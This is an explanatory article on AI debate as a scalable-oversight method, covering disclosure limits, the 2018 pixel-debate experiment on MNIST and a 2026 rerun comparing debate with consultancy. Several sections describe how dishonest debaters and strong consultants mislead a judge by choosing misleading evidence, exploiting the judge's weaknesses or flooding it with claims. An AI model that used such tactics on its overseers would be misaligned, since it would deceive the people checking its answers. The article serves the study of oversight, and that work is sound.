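# Limits on what AI debaters may disclose, and their effect on the judge's accuracy

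## How AI debate works and why the debaters' disclosures are limited

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than they do. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge decides who wins. The judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, cannot check the whole matter alone. Proponents hope that two capable debaters, each with a reason to expose the other's mistakes, will bring up whatever the judge needs to decide correctly. Researchers consider debate a form of scalable oversight, the search for supervision methods that keep working as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors.

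Many versions of debate limit how much the two sides may show the judge. A debater might be allowed to show only one pixel of a photograph, or a few sentences from a story the judge has not read. These limits follow from how debate works, though they can seem odd because the judge already has too little information.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the game while working at the AI company OpenAI. The simplest version goes like this:

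1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two may state the same one.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge looks at the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum reward), so each tries only to raise its own chance of winning.

A developer would train the debaters by having them debate each other many times, much as Go programs improve by self-play. After training, the developer can stop at step 2 and take the answer, because the purpose of the debate is to shape the system's answer at that step.

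In the paper's running example, two debaters argue about where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob counters that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply rather than covering every fact about beaches and February temperatures, and it ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii during the debate, she loses. In the paper's experiment on images of handwritten digits, this is a formal rule called precommitment. Each debater must state an answer before any evidence appears and may not change it.

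All the possible arguments about the vacation form a huge branching tree, and the judge sees one path through it. The judge can learn something about the tree from that path only if both debaters are strong. Similarly, an amateur who watches two Go professionals play one game learns something about which is better, even without being able to assess any of the moves. If Bob had a decisive objection and missed it, the judge learns much less from the path.

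The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a dishonest debater will tend to lose to an opponent who points out the lie, and training should push both sides towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one, which might hold in some settings and fail in others. It could fail, for example, because people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe.

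### What a limit is for

A disclosure limit caps how much of the hidden material the debaters may show the judge. One of its two purposes is to keep the judge from being overwhelmed. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the debate proposal, describes a judge who can reason about a few arguments at a time but cannot sift through the enormous set of possible ones. The debaters should do that sifting, and a debater who discloses everything leaves it to the judge.

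The limit also focuses the debate on the point where the debaters differ. A debater who can show only one thing has no reason to choose something the opponent concedes, so they choose something contested, and the dispute narrows towards something small enough to check. Irving similarly described the idea to Quanta Magazine as successive arguments that break a larger question into smaller components a judge can assess.

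The original rules offer some protection against flooding. A debater needs to refute only one of the opponent's points to win, so each extra point gives the opponent another chance to win. (Competitive human debating encourages flooding, because a team is penalized for every argument it leaves unanswered.) But this protection depends on the judge applying the rule. Irving and colleagues worry that a judge who hears one emotionally convincing point and one weak one will see the opponent refute the weak one and still believe the other.

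The best evidence on how much the sheer volume of information sways people comes from political persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement before and after. The experimenters randomly assigned the models different persuasion strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

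Accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, against fewer than 10 under other instructions, and 62% of its claims were accurate rather than 78%. The study suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people, because a large Llama model told to fabricate information made more false claims but became no more persuasive. Falsehoods look more like a byproduct of making many claims. This is still a problem for a judge, because a dishonest debater has no reason to make fewer claims if the audience responds to their number.

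Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the effect of volume more directly by restricting the AI's output. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for cash prizes. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further. They also wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The experimenters then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed. By then, 43 of the debaters had also had two four-hour coaching sessions. The AI's lead over the debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants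 were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had made things up. Most of the persuasion wore off within months, but a judge rules before it has had time to fade.

Only part of this applies to debate. Participants heard one persuader with no opponent, and they were forming opinions on policy rather than deciding a question with a known answer. The throttle changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. An equally talkative opponent might cancel much of the advantage, but a human judge probably won't discount how much a debater says without help.

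These experiments throttled words, which many disclosure limits leave alone. A rule can cap at least three different things:

- the evidence that the debaters show, such as pixels, facts or quotations;
- the words they speak;
- the facts that the judge may check.

Capping the evidence debaters may reveal does little to stop them from flooding the judge with arguments if they can talk without limit. In one informal game about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, each debater may reveal only one pixel but may say anything at any length. Capping the number of checks the judge can make doesn't limit what the debaters say either. It makes the judge choose what to check, and the best available guide is where the debaters disagree.

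Experimenters also hide material from judges to imitate a gap in reasoning ability, which affects how their results should be interpreted. Debate is meant for AI systems that reason better than their judges, but such systems were rare in 2018, so Irving and colleagues suggested showing the debaters information that the judge couldn't see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, call this an artificial limit on the judge. In their tests with hidden articles, judges did best when they read the article themselves, without a debate. Because a disclosure limit withholds information, it makes sense as a practical measure only when the judge could not have handled all the material.

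### Verified disclosures and free claims

Limiting how much evidence debaters may disclose is useful only if they can't fake it. Suppose Alice and Bob argue over whether a coin landed heads or tails, and nobody ever uncovers it. Bob can match any argument Alice makes for heads with one for tails. Irving and colleagues use this example to explain why debate about hidden material works only if the revealed part cannot be a lie. If the coin landed heads and Alice can uncover it, that one disclosure settles the debate, so Bob has little reason to lie. If she can only show a photograph that she might have doctored, limiting each debater to one photograph leaves the judge no better off than with no photographs.

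A verified disclosure is a piece of the hidden material that the rules guarantee to be genuine, such as a real pixel or a quotation that software has matched against the source text. Kenton and colleagues gave their debaters and judges a tool for matching quotations. A free claim is anything else a debater says, and it may be false. Revealing a pixel makes the claim "this pixel is green" checkable, but "this pixel is part of the cat's eye" is still a free claim.

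Verified disclosures can also mislead the judge. The dishonest debater, who argues for a false answer, cannot forge pixels but can choose which real ones to show. Experiments are needed to test whether the honest debater's choices outweigh the misleading ones, because the answer depends on the material and the judge.

### Consultancy, and what "accuracy" means

To test whether an opponent helps the judge, experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy. In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can question it but hears no opponent. Michael and colleagues introduced this baseline in 2023, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

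Irving and colleagues formalize the difference between a lone adviser and one who faces an opponent. Let H be the judge, a procedure that returns 1 when the material in front of it is convincing. A lone adviser with question q wins if there is some statement x for which H(q, x) = 1. An adviser with an opponent wins if there is some x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible reply y. If the judge has weaknesses, a lone adviser can win by finding one, and better advisers are better at finding them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

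Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat this form of consultancy on all their tasks, but they consider it a weak baseline because the judge hears only the argument for the wrong answer in half the cases. They also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would have given. The consultant chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of task, and the judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong.

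Experimenters score these games in several ways. Judge accuracy is the share of cases in which the judge's final answer is correct. The honest win rate is the share of cases with an honest debater or adviser that the honest party wins. Selection accuracy is the share of cases in which the first debater or the consultant commits to a true answer. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 study, treats selection accuracy as the main measure because the quality of the AI's own answers is what matters after training.

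A hypothetical example shows how the three differ. On 100 questions with two possible answers each, a consultant commits to the true answer on 70 and the false answer on 30. The judge accepts 63 of the 70 true answers and 18 of the 30 false ones. If an opponent is added who always defends the other answer, the judge might side with the first debater on 60 of the 70 and only 6 of the 30.

| Measure | Consultancy | Debate |
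|---|---|---|
| Selection accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Honest win rate | 63 of 70 = 90% | 60 + 24 of 100 = 84% |
| Judge accuracy | 63 + 12 of 100 = 75% | 60 + 24 of 100 = 84% |

Adding an opponent lowered the honest win rate but raised judge accuracy. The two measures are the same in a two-answer debate with opposed sides, because one debater is always honest. They differ in the consultancy, because the consultant's 90% honest win rate leaves out the 30 cases in which it argued for something false. Selection accuracy hasn't changed, but training would probably change it, because a false answer wins 60% of the time in the consultancy and 20% in the debate.

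In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) base their preferred measure on this gap. The measure is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives to an agent's answer when the agent argues for the truth, minus the logarithm of that probability when the agent argues for a falsehood. If the acceptance rates above stand in for those probabilities, the consultancy scores ln 0.90 − ln 0.60, about 0.41, and the debate scores ln 0.86 − ln 0.20, about 1.46.

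One objection to judge accuracy is that a judge can score well without overseeing anything. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed whatever this single adviser said would look excellent, but would not notice if the adviser started lying. The objection is strongest for open consultancy, as in this example. Judge accuracy remains a reasonable measure when two identical debaters make their statements simultaneously, because the new measure then amounts to a version of the judge's score.

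## The 2018 experiment: revealing a few pixels of a handwritten digit

The paper that proposed debate also reports the first experiment on it, which used about the tightest disclosure limit one could set. Two programs see a picture of a handwritten digit and dispute which digit it is, while the judge sees only the few pixels they choose to reveal. The debaters may reveal four pixels in total in one version and six in the other. Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a real debate, so Irving and colleagues designed the experiment without language. Each debater names a digit at the start and can then argue only by revealing pixels.

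### How a game works

The pictures come from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale scans. Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels and shows one digit from 0 to 9 in white on a black background.

The judge is a small image-recognition network from a programming tutorial, with only its input changed. One layer of the input marks which pixels the judge may see, and a second gives their brightness. Irving and colleagues trained one judge to name the digit from six randomly picked nonzero pixels (pixels with some ink in them) and another to do so from four. The six-pixel judge reached 59.4% accuracy and the four-pixel judge 48.2%, compared with about 10% for blind guessing. The researchers then froze both judges, because training them alongside the debaters would have required the right answers during the debates, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has those answers.

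A game with precommitment then goes like this:

1. The honest debater names the true digit, and the dishonest debater names a different one.
2. They take turns revealing one nonzero pixel each until the judge has four or six, so each debater contributes two or three.
3. The judge gives each of the ten digits a score based on those pixels. The debater whose digit scores higher wins, and the other eight scores don't matter.

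Every revealed pixel is a verified disclosure, and the named digit is a free claim. The network does not receive the named digit as input. The program uses it only in step 3, when it compares the two scores.

In the announcement post, Irving and colleagues describe a game about a picture of a 5. Alice claims that it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. Bob, who is honest, reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes have no ink. After six pixels are revealed, the judge correctly favours the 5.

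The debaters, which are not trained, choose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs. Before each move, the program tries 10,000 possible continuations, called rollouts, and uses the judge network to score the pixels at the end of each one. It then plays the move it explored most often. Both debaters can therefore test possible moves on the actual judge thousands of times before choosing a pixel. Irving and colleagues intended this as a model of debaters at the limit of their ability. A debater facing a human judge would instead have to predict what would persuade that person.

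Each picture allows nine possible lies. The experimenters ran a separate game for each one and gave the picture to the dishonest debater if any of the nine lies won. The honest debater therefore had to beat all nine, which made it more vulnerable to mistakes in the search. For example, if it should beat every lie but blunders in 1% of games, the chance of at least one blunder in nine games is 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. To reduce this effect, the experimenters averaged three games with different random seeds for each lie. Averaging raised the honest debater's win rate from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four.

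In another version of the experiment without precommitment, the dishonest debater names no digit in advance and wins if the judge gives any wrong digit the highest score.

### The results

The table gives the judge's accuracy on random pixels and the share of pictures that the honest debater won in each kind of debate.

| Pixels | Who moves first | Random pixels | Debate without precommitment | Debate with precommitment |
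|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest debater | – | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | Dishonest debater | – | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | Average of both | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | Honest debater | – | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | Dishonest debater | – | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | Average of both | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The main result is that, with six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% on random pixels to 88.9% in debate with precommitment. Some of this improvement might just come from easier scoring. On random pixels the judge has to find the right digit among ten, while in the debate it only has to rank two digits, which a coin flip would do correctly half the time.

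The rule about the nine lies removes this problem. Take one fixed set of pixels, and write s(d) for the score that the judge gives to digit d. If t is the true digit, the honest debater beats a lie ℓ when s(t) > s(ℓ). To win the picture it has to beat all nine lies, so s(t) must be higher than each of the other nine scores. That is the same as saying that the true digit has the highest score of all ten, which is exactly when the judge gets a random-pixel picture right. So if the debaters had shown the same random pixels in all nine games, the honest debater would have won 59.4% of pictures with six pixels and 48.2% with four. (If nine independent coin flips had decided the games, it would have won one picture in 512.)

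In the actual debates the pixels vary between the nine games, because the honest debater knows which lie it is up against. The gain over random pixels therefore has two sources, and the version without precommitment helps to separate them. In that version the debaters reveal one set of pixels and the judge chooses among all ten digits, so it differs from the random-pixel test only in that two opponents pick the pixels. With six pixels, this raises the judge's accuracy by 15.0 points, to 74.4%, and precommitment adds another 14.5. With four pixels, the debaters' choices add 11.5 points and precommitment adds 25.5.

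The first of these gains may seem surprising, since the dishonest debater picks half of the pixels. Irving and colleagues suggest that a picture probably contains more pixels that are convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. The averages fit this explanation, but the gain can be small. In the four-pixel game without precommitment, an honest debater who moves first wins 51.0% of the time, less than three percentage points above the judge's accuracy with random pixels.

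The same row shows how much the order of moves can matter. Without precommitment, the honest debater does 17.4 points better moving second than first in the four-pixel version, and 14.1 points better in the six-pixel version. With precommitment, the difference is about 3 points in both.

Moving second can't be a disadvantage if both sides play perfectly, because the second player can copy any winning strategy the first player has. The second player starts with that strategy's opening pixel, whatever the opponent has just shown. After that, it responds to the opponent's previous pixel and ignores the latest one. The final set of pixels could also have come up if it had moved first, so the strategy still wins. But the debaters' search isn't perfect, and the last player to move has an easier search, which may explain some of the gap.

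A large gap of this kind may be a warning sign. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a mathematical model inspired by the pixel game and concludes that if swapping the order of the arguments changes the payoffs a lot, the debate is probably far from favouring the truth. The model's debaters answer with numbers rather than digits, so the result doesn't apply exactly to the pixel game. But it is consistent with the table, where the gap is widest in the version with the lowest honest win rate.

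### Why precommitment matters so much

With precommitment, the honest debater knows which rival digit it has to rule out, and three pixels are often enough to do that. In the example with the 5, Bob knows that Alice has claimed a 6, so he can reveal all three of his pixels in the top right corner. If she had claimed a 3, he would do better to reveal the short vertical stroke at the upper left, because a 3 usually has no ink there.

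Without precommitment, Bob has to guard against every wrong digit. If he starts with the top right corner, Alice can abandon the 6 and reveal pixels that suit a 3. She doesn't need a particular digit in mind, because her pixels only have to confuse the judge into choosing any wrong digit. If she had committed to a 6, she would gain nothing from the judge mistaking the picture for a 3.

The two versions differ in the order of their logical quantifiers:

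- With precommitment, the honest debater wins the picture if for every lie ℓ there is a way of playing that ends with s(t) > s(ℓ).
- Without it, the honest debater wins only if there is a single way of playing that ends with s(t) > s(ℓ) for every ℓ.

An honest debater who can meet the second condition can also meet the first by playing the same way against each lie. So under perfect play, precommitment never hurts the honest debater, and it helps whenever different lies call for different evidence. The dishonest debater can still choose any lie, and the scoring assumes it chooses the best one, but it can no longer change the lie in response to the pixels already revealed.

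Precommitment, which makes the dishonest debater name its answer, matters more when the disclosure limit is tight. It adds 25.5 percentage points to the judge's accuracy in the four-pixel game and 14.5 in the six-pixel game, probably because a debater with only two pixels is unlikely to rule out all nine other digits. Precommitment also raised the judge's accuracy more than two extra pixels did. The judge was right 85.2% of the time with four pixels and precommitment, compared with 74.4% with six pixels and no precommitment.

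Irving and colleagues think this result explains why short debates can work at all. When a debater declares its position in advance, the other side has far fewer possible arguments to cover. They acknowledge that the rule is unnatural for people, who often learn from each other during a discussion and revise their views. An honest debater who discovered its own mistake halfway through would lose for admitting it. The pixel game avoids this problem because both debaters see the whole image from the start. The rule would be harsher in debates where the honest side might be mistaken. Irving and colleagues respond that they care about how debaters behave at the end of training, when both should already be using their best arguments.

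### Which lies succeed

In the six-pixel game with precommitment, the dishonest debater still wins on 11.1% of the pictures, mostly by claiming that the digit is an 8 or a 9. Passing off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9, is particularly easy. When the judge sees random pixels instead of a debate, its mistakes are spread fairly evenly over the digits.

Irving and colleagues trace this to the rule that debaters may reveal only nonzero pixels. Closing both loops of a 5 roughly makes an 8, so almost every inked pixel in the 5 is also consistent with an 8. The 5 differs in having gaps on the upper right and lower left. Revealing a single blank pixel where an 8 should have ink would refute the claim that the 5 is an 8, but the rules forbid it. The 4 and the 9 differ in the same way, because many people write a 4 with an open top and a 9 has a closed one. The reverse lie, that an 8 is a 5, should be much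 harder because the opponent can reveal the extra strokes.

"AI safety via debate" offers this as a likely explanation, but it includes no run of the game with black pixels allowed. The explanation is plausible, since both confusions the paper names go from a digit with a gap to a digit without it. But allowing black pixels might have created other problems. Most of an MNIST picture is black, so a random pixel would give the judge much less information, and the debaters would have many more moves to search.

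A rule that guarantees every disclosure is genuine can still favour one side if it lets debaters prove that something is present but not that it is absent. Quotations from a story have this weakness, as pixels do, because a debater can't quote a sentence the story doesn't contain.

A judge that considered why the debaters chose their pixels could have solved part of this problem without any black pixels. If the picture really were an 8, the debater who claims an 8 would benefit from revealing the strokes that close the loops, since they would prove its claim. When it reveals other pixels instead, the judge has reason to suspect that those strokes don't exist. The frozen network can't make this inference because it learned from randomly chosen pixels and treats the debaters' pixels as a random sample too. Its input also doesn't show which debater revealed which pixel or what either of them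 claimed.

### What the design leaves open

The results are hard to generalize because the judge doesn't know that the debaters select the pixels. A judge who understood the game might catch more lies, but optimized debaters might find weaknesses in a more complicated judge that a small network doesn't have. The judge in Kovařík and Carey's model is also unaware of the selection. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the 2026 rerun of the experiment, instead trains judges on the pixels that the debaters select.

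Random pixels are also a weak baseline for debate. They represent a judge with no adviser, so beating them shows that informed debaters are better than none, but not that the judge needs two. A single honest adviser choosing six pixels would probably do very well, and a single dishonest one might badly mislead the judge, but the experiment tested neither. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) later compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from only one adviser. The consultant gets twice a single debater's allowance of words and quotations, so that the judge sees as much material in both formats. The equivalent in the pixel game would be one adviser choosing all four or all six pixels.

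The experimenters also assigned the honest and dishonest roles, so the debaters never chose which answer to defend. The experimenters reasoned that if honesty beats every lie, a debater trained to play as well as possible would end up honest. By that argument, the six-pixel game gives a debater good reason to tell the truth on about 89% of pictures. On the rest, at least one lie beats the truth. The experiment didn't measure what a debater would learn to say about those pictures if it could pick its own answer, so it has no figure for selection accuracy.

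A neural network judged every game. Irving and colleagues describe it as a metaphorical stand-in for a human and call the experiment quite preliminary. The network has no prior opinion about whether a picture shows a 4, and debaters can't flatter it or wear it down with talk, so the experiment doesn't test the worry that people believe whatever they want to hear.

The experiment is least informative about the disclosure limit itself. It tested only two limits, four pixels and six, and the looser one gave the better result in every version of the game. With precommitment, the honest debater won 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six. Nothing suggests that the judge would have done worse with more pixels. In the 2026 rerun, a similar small network that saw whole MNIST digits classified 99% of them correctly. The limit was there to handicap the judge, and the experiment doesn't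 support using limits to protect against flooding, because that would require a judge who gets worse when the debaters show more.

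## The 2026 rerun: the pixel game against a single adviser, with trained judges

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports a rerun of the pixel game. The experimenters, who also published their code and trained networks, added a baseline that the 2018 experiment lacked, a single adviser who chooses all the evidence. They also trained some judges on the evidence the agents choose to show. They found that an opponent protects an untrained judge from a strong adviser, but adds almost nothing once the judge has learned from selected evidence.

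### Four cells out of 36

The pictures come from three standard ten-class collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The experimenters also made a "whitened" copy of each, for six datasets in all. In a whitened copy, all ten classes have the same average picture and the same correlations between pixels. Linear classifiers do no better than chance on these copies, so a judge has to pick up subtler patterns.

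The experimenters divided each picture into 36 cells. The judge sees four, which can be chosen in 58,905 ways. The agents may reveal any cell, including the blank ones that the 2018 rules excluded. On MNIST, revealing blank cells may not help much, because the background is black and the program blacks out the hidden cells too.

As in 2018, the basic judge was a small network trained on randomly chosen evidence. With four random cells, it named the right digit in 60.6% of MNIST pictures, while a second network that saw whole pictures reached 99.2%. The experimenters then searched for the four cells that would make the judge most confident of the second network's answer. With those cells, the judge's accuracy came within 0.2 percentage points of the second network's on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and within 2.3 points on the hardest dataset. So four cells are enough for the judge to nearly match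 the second network if whoever picks them backs the right answer.

In the consultancy version, the consultant sees the whole picture, names a class of its own choosing and reveals four cells. The forum post *Open consultancy* argues that letting even an untrusted AI choose can work, provided that developers train it to be as convincing as possible. The consultant in the image game is exactly that convincing. If J(c | m) is the judge's confidence in class c after seeing the set of cells m, the consultant picks the class and cells that achieve

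max over c, max over m, of J(c | m).

The adviser has access to the true class but is not rewarded for naming it, so its selection accuracy is the share of pictures on which the most convincing claim is true.

In a debate, the first debater names a class and each side reveals two cells. The two-turn version has the first debater reveal both of its cells before the opponent replies with two. In the four-turn version they alternate, one cell at a time. Against the frozen judge, the opponent names no class and only tries to lower the judge's confidence in the first debater's. In two turns, with x and y for the two pairs of cells, the first debater aims for

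max over c, max over x, min over y, of J(c | x, y).

### Quantilizers: agents of adjustable strength

An agent that always finds the best move tests a protocol under the greatest possible pressure. To test weaker agents too, the experimenters used quantilizers, an idea from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Taylor proposed them for AI systems whose goals omit something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of a system that is told to make money on the stock market and would do so even if it caused a crash.

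A quantilizer starts with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the things a human might do. It ranks those actions by how well they serve the stated goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm, however one measures it, can't exceed 1/q times the original expected harm.

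In the image game, the trusted distribution is a uniformly random choice of cells, and an agent picks at random among its best k options. With k = 1 it always makes the best move, and when k covers every option it plays at random. Suppose 6 of the 58,905 sets of cells would badly mislead the judge about some picture. A random choice would pick one of them about 0.01% of the time. An agent choosing among its best 589 sets would pick one at most about 1% of the time, while an agent with k = 1 might pick one every time.

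The quantilized consultant plays in two steps:

1. For each class, it finds the k sets of cells that make the judge most confident of that class, and averages the judge's confidence over them. It names the class with the highest average.
2. It shows the judge one of the k sets for that class, chosen at random.

The consultant still chooses its class deliberately, because it would be right only about 10% of the time if it also picked the class at random.

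A made-up example shows how a stronger consultant can do worse. On a picture of a 4, the judge's confidence, averaged across all sets of cells, might be 60% for a 4 and only 30% for a 9. But one peculiar set might make the judge 99.9% sure of a 9, while no set makes it more than 99.8% sure of a 4. The strongest consultant would therefore claim a 9, while the weakest, which averages over every set, would claim a 4.

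The weakest consultant and the weakest debater both name the class that the judge would favour on average over all possible sets of four cells, which takes no skill in choosing evidence. The experimenters use this average as a baseline for both protocols. It is much harder to beat than a single random draw. On MNIST, it picks the right digit 93.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a judge that sees four random cells once.

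### A frozen judge

The experimenters first froze the judge and let the agents search every possible play. The table's first column gives the judge's own accuracy on four random cells. The other columns give the share of pictures on which the consultant or first debater named the true class.

| Dataset | Judge on four random cells | Average over all sets | Consultancy, full strength | Two-turn debate, full strength | Four-turn debate, full strength |
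|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 93.3% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 79.6% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 40.3% |

Consultancy gets worse as the consultant gets stronger. Selection accuracy falls on all six datasets from the weakest consultant to the strongest, by 3.1 to 22.8 points. On whitened FashionMNIST, the strongest consultant names the true class less often than the judge would by looking at four random cells, even though the consultant sees the whole image.

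Debate holds up much better. At full strength its selection accuracy is 4.8 to 22.9 points above consultancy's, but most of this lead comes from consultancy's decline, so it is weaker evidence for having an opponent than its size suggests. When both debaters are equally strong, debate at its best strength beats the average over random cells by only 2.9 points on whitened FashionMNIST, 1.9 on MNIST and less than one on the other four datasets. On most of the datasets, it also stays far below the network that sees whole pictures.

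The experimenters conclude that the opponent mostly keeps the first debater away from rare, misleading sets of cells. The rules of the game make this plausible. A consultant controls all four cells, so it can create a false impression that depends on one exact combination. A debater in the two-turn game controls only two, and the opponent can answer with any of 561 pairs, so a false claim works only if it holds up against all of them. Random selection gives similar protection more easily, because an agent that averages over thousands of sets can't rely on one rare combination.

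This benefit is more modest than the one theorists hope for, in which an opponent helps the judge settle questions that no lone adviser could prove to it. It could still be valuable, because in practice people may not know how much to weaken an adviser, and debate stayed fairly accurate at full strength.

The judge's own accuracy, by contrast, rises and then falls as the consultant gets stronger on five of the six datasets, because the consultant first finds clearer evidence and then exploits the judge's mistakes. Accuracy peaks when the consultant is 78% to 95% of the way to full strength. On the sixth dataset, plain MNIST, it keeps rising until the consultant reaches full strength. When each protocol is run at the strength that makes the judge most accurate, with equally strong debaters, the judge is more accurate under consultancy on four datasets and under debate on two, where debate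 leads by at most 1.2 points.

Making only the opponent stronger generally makes the first debater's claim slightly more honest but the judge less accurate. The opponent chooses cells to lower the judge's confidence, even when the claim is true. This also makes the comparison of judge accuracy a little unfair to debate, since the opponent chooses two of the four cells. The experimenters suggest giving the first debater three cells and the opponent one, but they didn't test this.

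### A trained judge

The frozen judge takes selected cells for a random sample. To remove this handicap, the experimenters trained new judges on the evidence that each protocol produces. Every training step works like this:

1. The agents look for their best play against the current judge.
2. The judge sees the resulting cells and gives a probability for each of the ten classes.
3. The program adjusts the judge to put more probability on the true class.

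After each adjustment the agents search again, so a trick that fooled the judge earlier may stop working.

Irving and colleagues avoided this training because it uses the right answers. The 2026 experimenters accept that it isn't a realistic way to supervise an AI, but they want to know why debate works when it does. The theory behind debate assumes a judge who lacks computing power but has no exploitable biases, so an advantage that disappears with training probably came from the judge's biases. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes earlier text debates in which the judge learned alongside the debaters.

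Every protocol had a search budget of 1,296 plays per picture. The consultant tried 1,296 random sets of four cells. In the two-turn debate, the first debater tried 36 pairs, and the opponent tried 36 pairs in reply to each. In the four-turn debate, the debaters considered six cells at each turn, for a total of 6⁴ = 1,296 plays.

The experimenters tried three rules for the opponent. It could name no class and simply attack the first debater's, name its own class before any cells appeared, or name its own class after all four. They also trained one set of judges that saw only the cells, as in 2018, and another set that saw the named classes too. These are the results on MNIST:

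| Protocol | Judge accuracy, classes hidden | Selection accuracy, classes hidden | Judge accuracy, classes shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 95.8% | – | 94.4% |
| Debate, opponent names no class, 2 turns | 92.3% | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Debate, opponent names no class, 4 turns | 85.2% | 86.8% | 88.9% |
| Debate, opponent names a class early, 2 turns | 58.4% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Debate, opponent names a class early, 4 turns | 58.6% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
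| Debate, opponent names a class last, 2 turns | 87.8% | 88.1% | 94.1% |
| Debate, opponent names a class last, 4 turns | 81.4% | 84.6% | 88.8% |

No form of debate clearly beats consultancy here. MNIST leaves little room for improvement, but whitened FashionMNIST leaves plenty, since a network given whole pictures classifies 97.0% of them correctly. With the classes shown, selection accuracy there is 75.5% for consultancy and 76.2% for the best form of debate. In a smaller run on CIFAR-10 with equal search budgets, two-turn debate scored 46.0% and consultancy 44.9%, but the experimenters estimate that this difference is not statistically significant.

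Training the judge also seems to change what a stronger consultant does. In another run on whitened FashionMNIST, the experimenters gave the consultant either 324 or 1,296 sets of cells to search, and trained a separate judge for each. The consultant with the larger search named the true class more often (76.6% versus 73.6%). The rise on CIFAR-10 was smaller, and two search sizes don't establish a trend. With the frozen judge, selection accuracy had fallen as the consultant got stronger.

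When the judge can see the named classes, its accuracy almost exactly equals selection accuracy, because it has learned to accept whatever class the first debater or consultant claims. Such a judge could easily become useless, since an agent that is always believed has no reason to tell the truth. Training prevents this by penalizing the judge for believing false claims. The judge lowers its confidence when the cells look wrong for the claimed class, so the agent does better with a claim the cells can support. Some lies still succeed because the judge can't detect them from four cells.

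This balance depends on what the judge learns to predict. In an abandoned version of the experiment, the judge gave only the probability that the first debater's claim was correct. Selection accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of blind guessing, for ten of the 13 judges, and the best of the others reached 20.4%, even though the judges' training scores improved throughout. One likely explanation is that a judge facing mostly false claims can do well by rejecting everything, which leaves the agent with no reason to prefer a true claim. A judge that has to name the right class can't do well this way.

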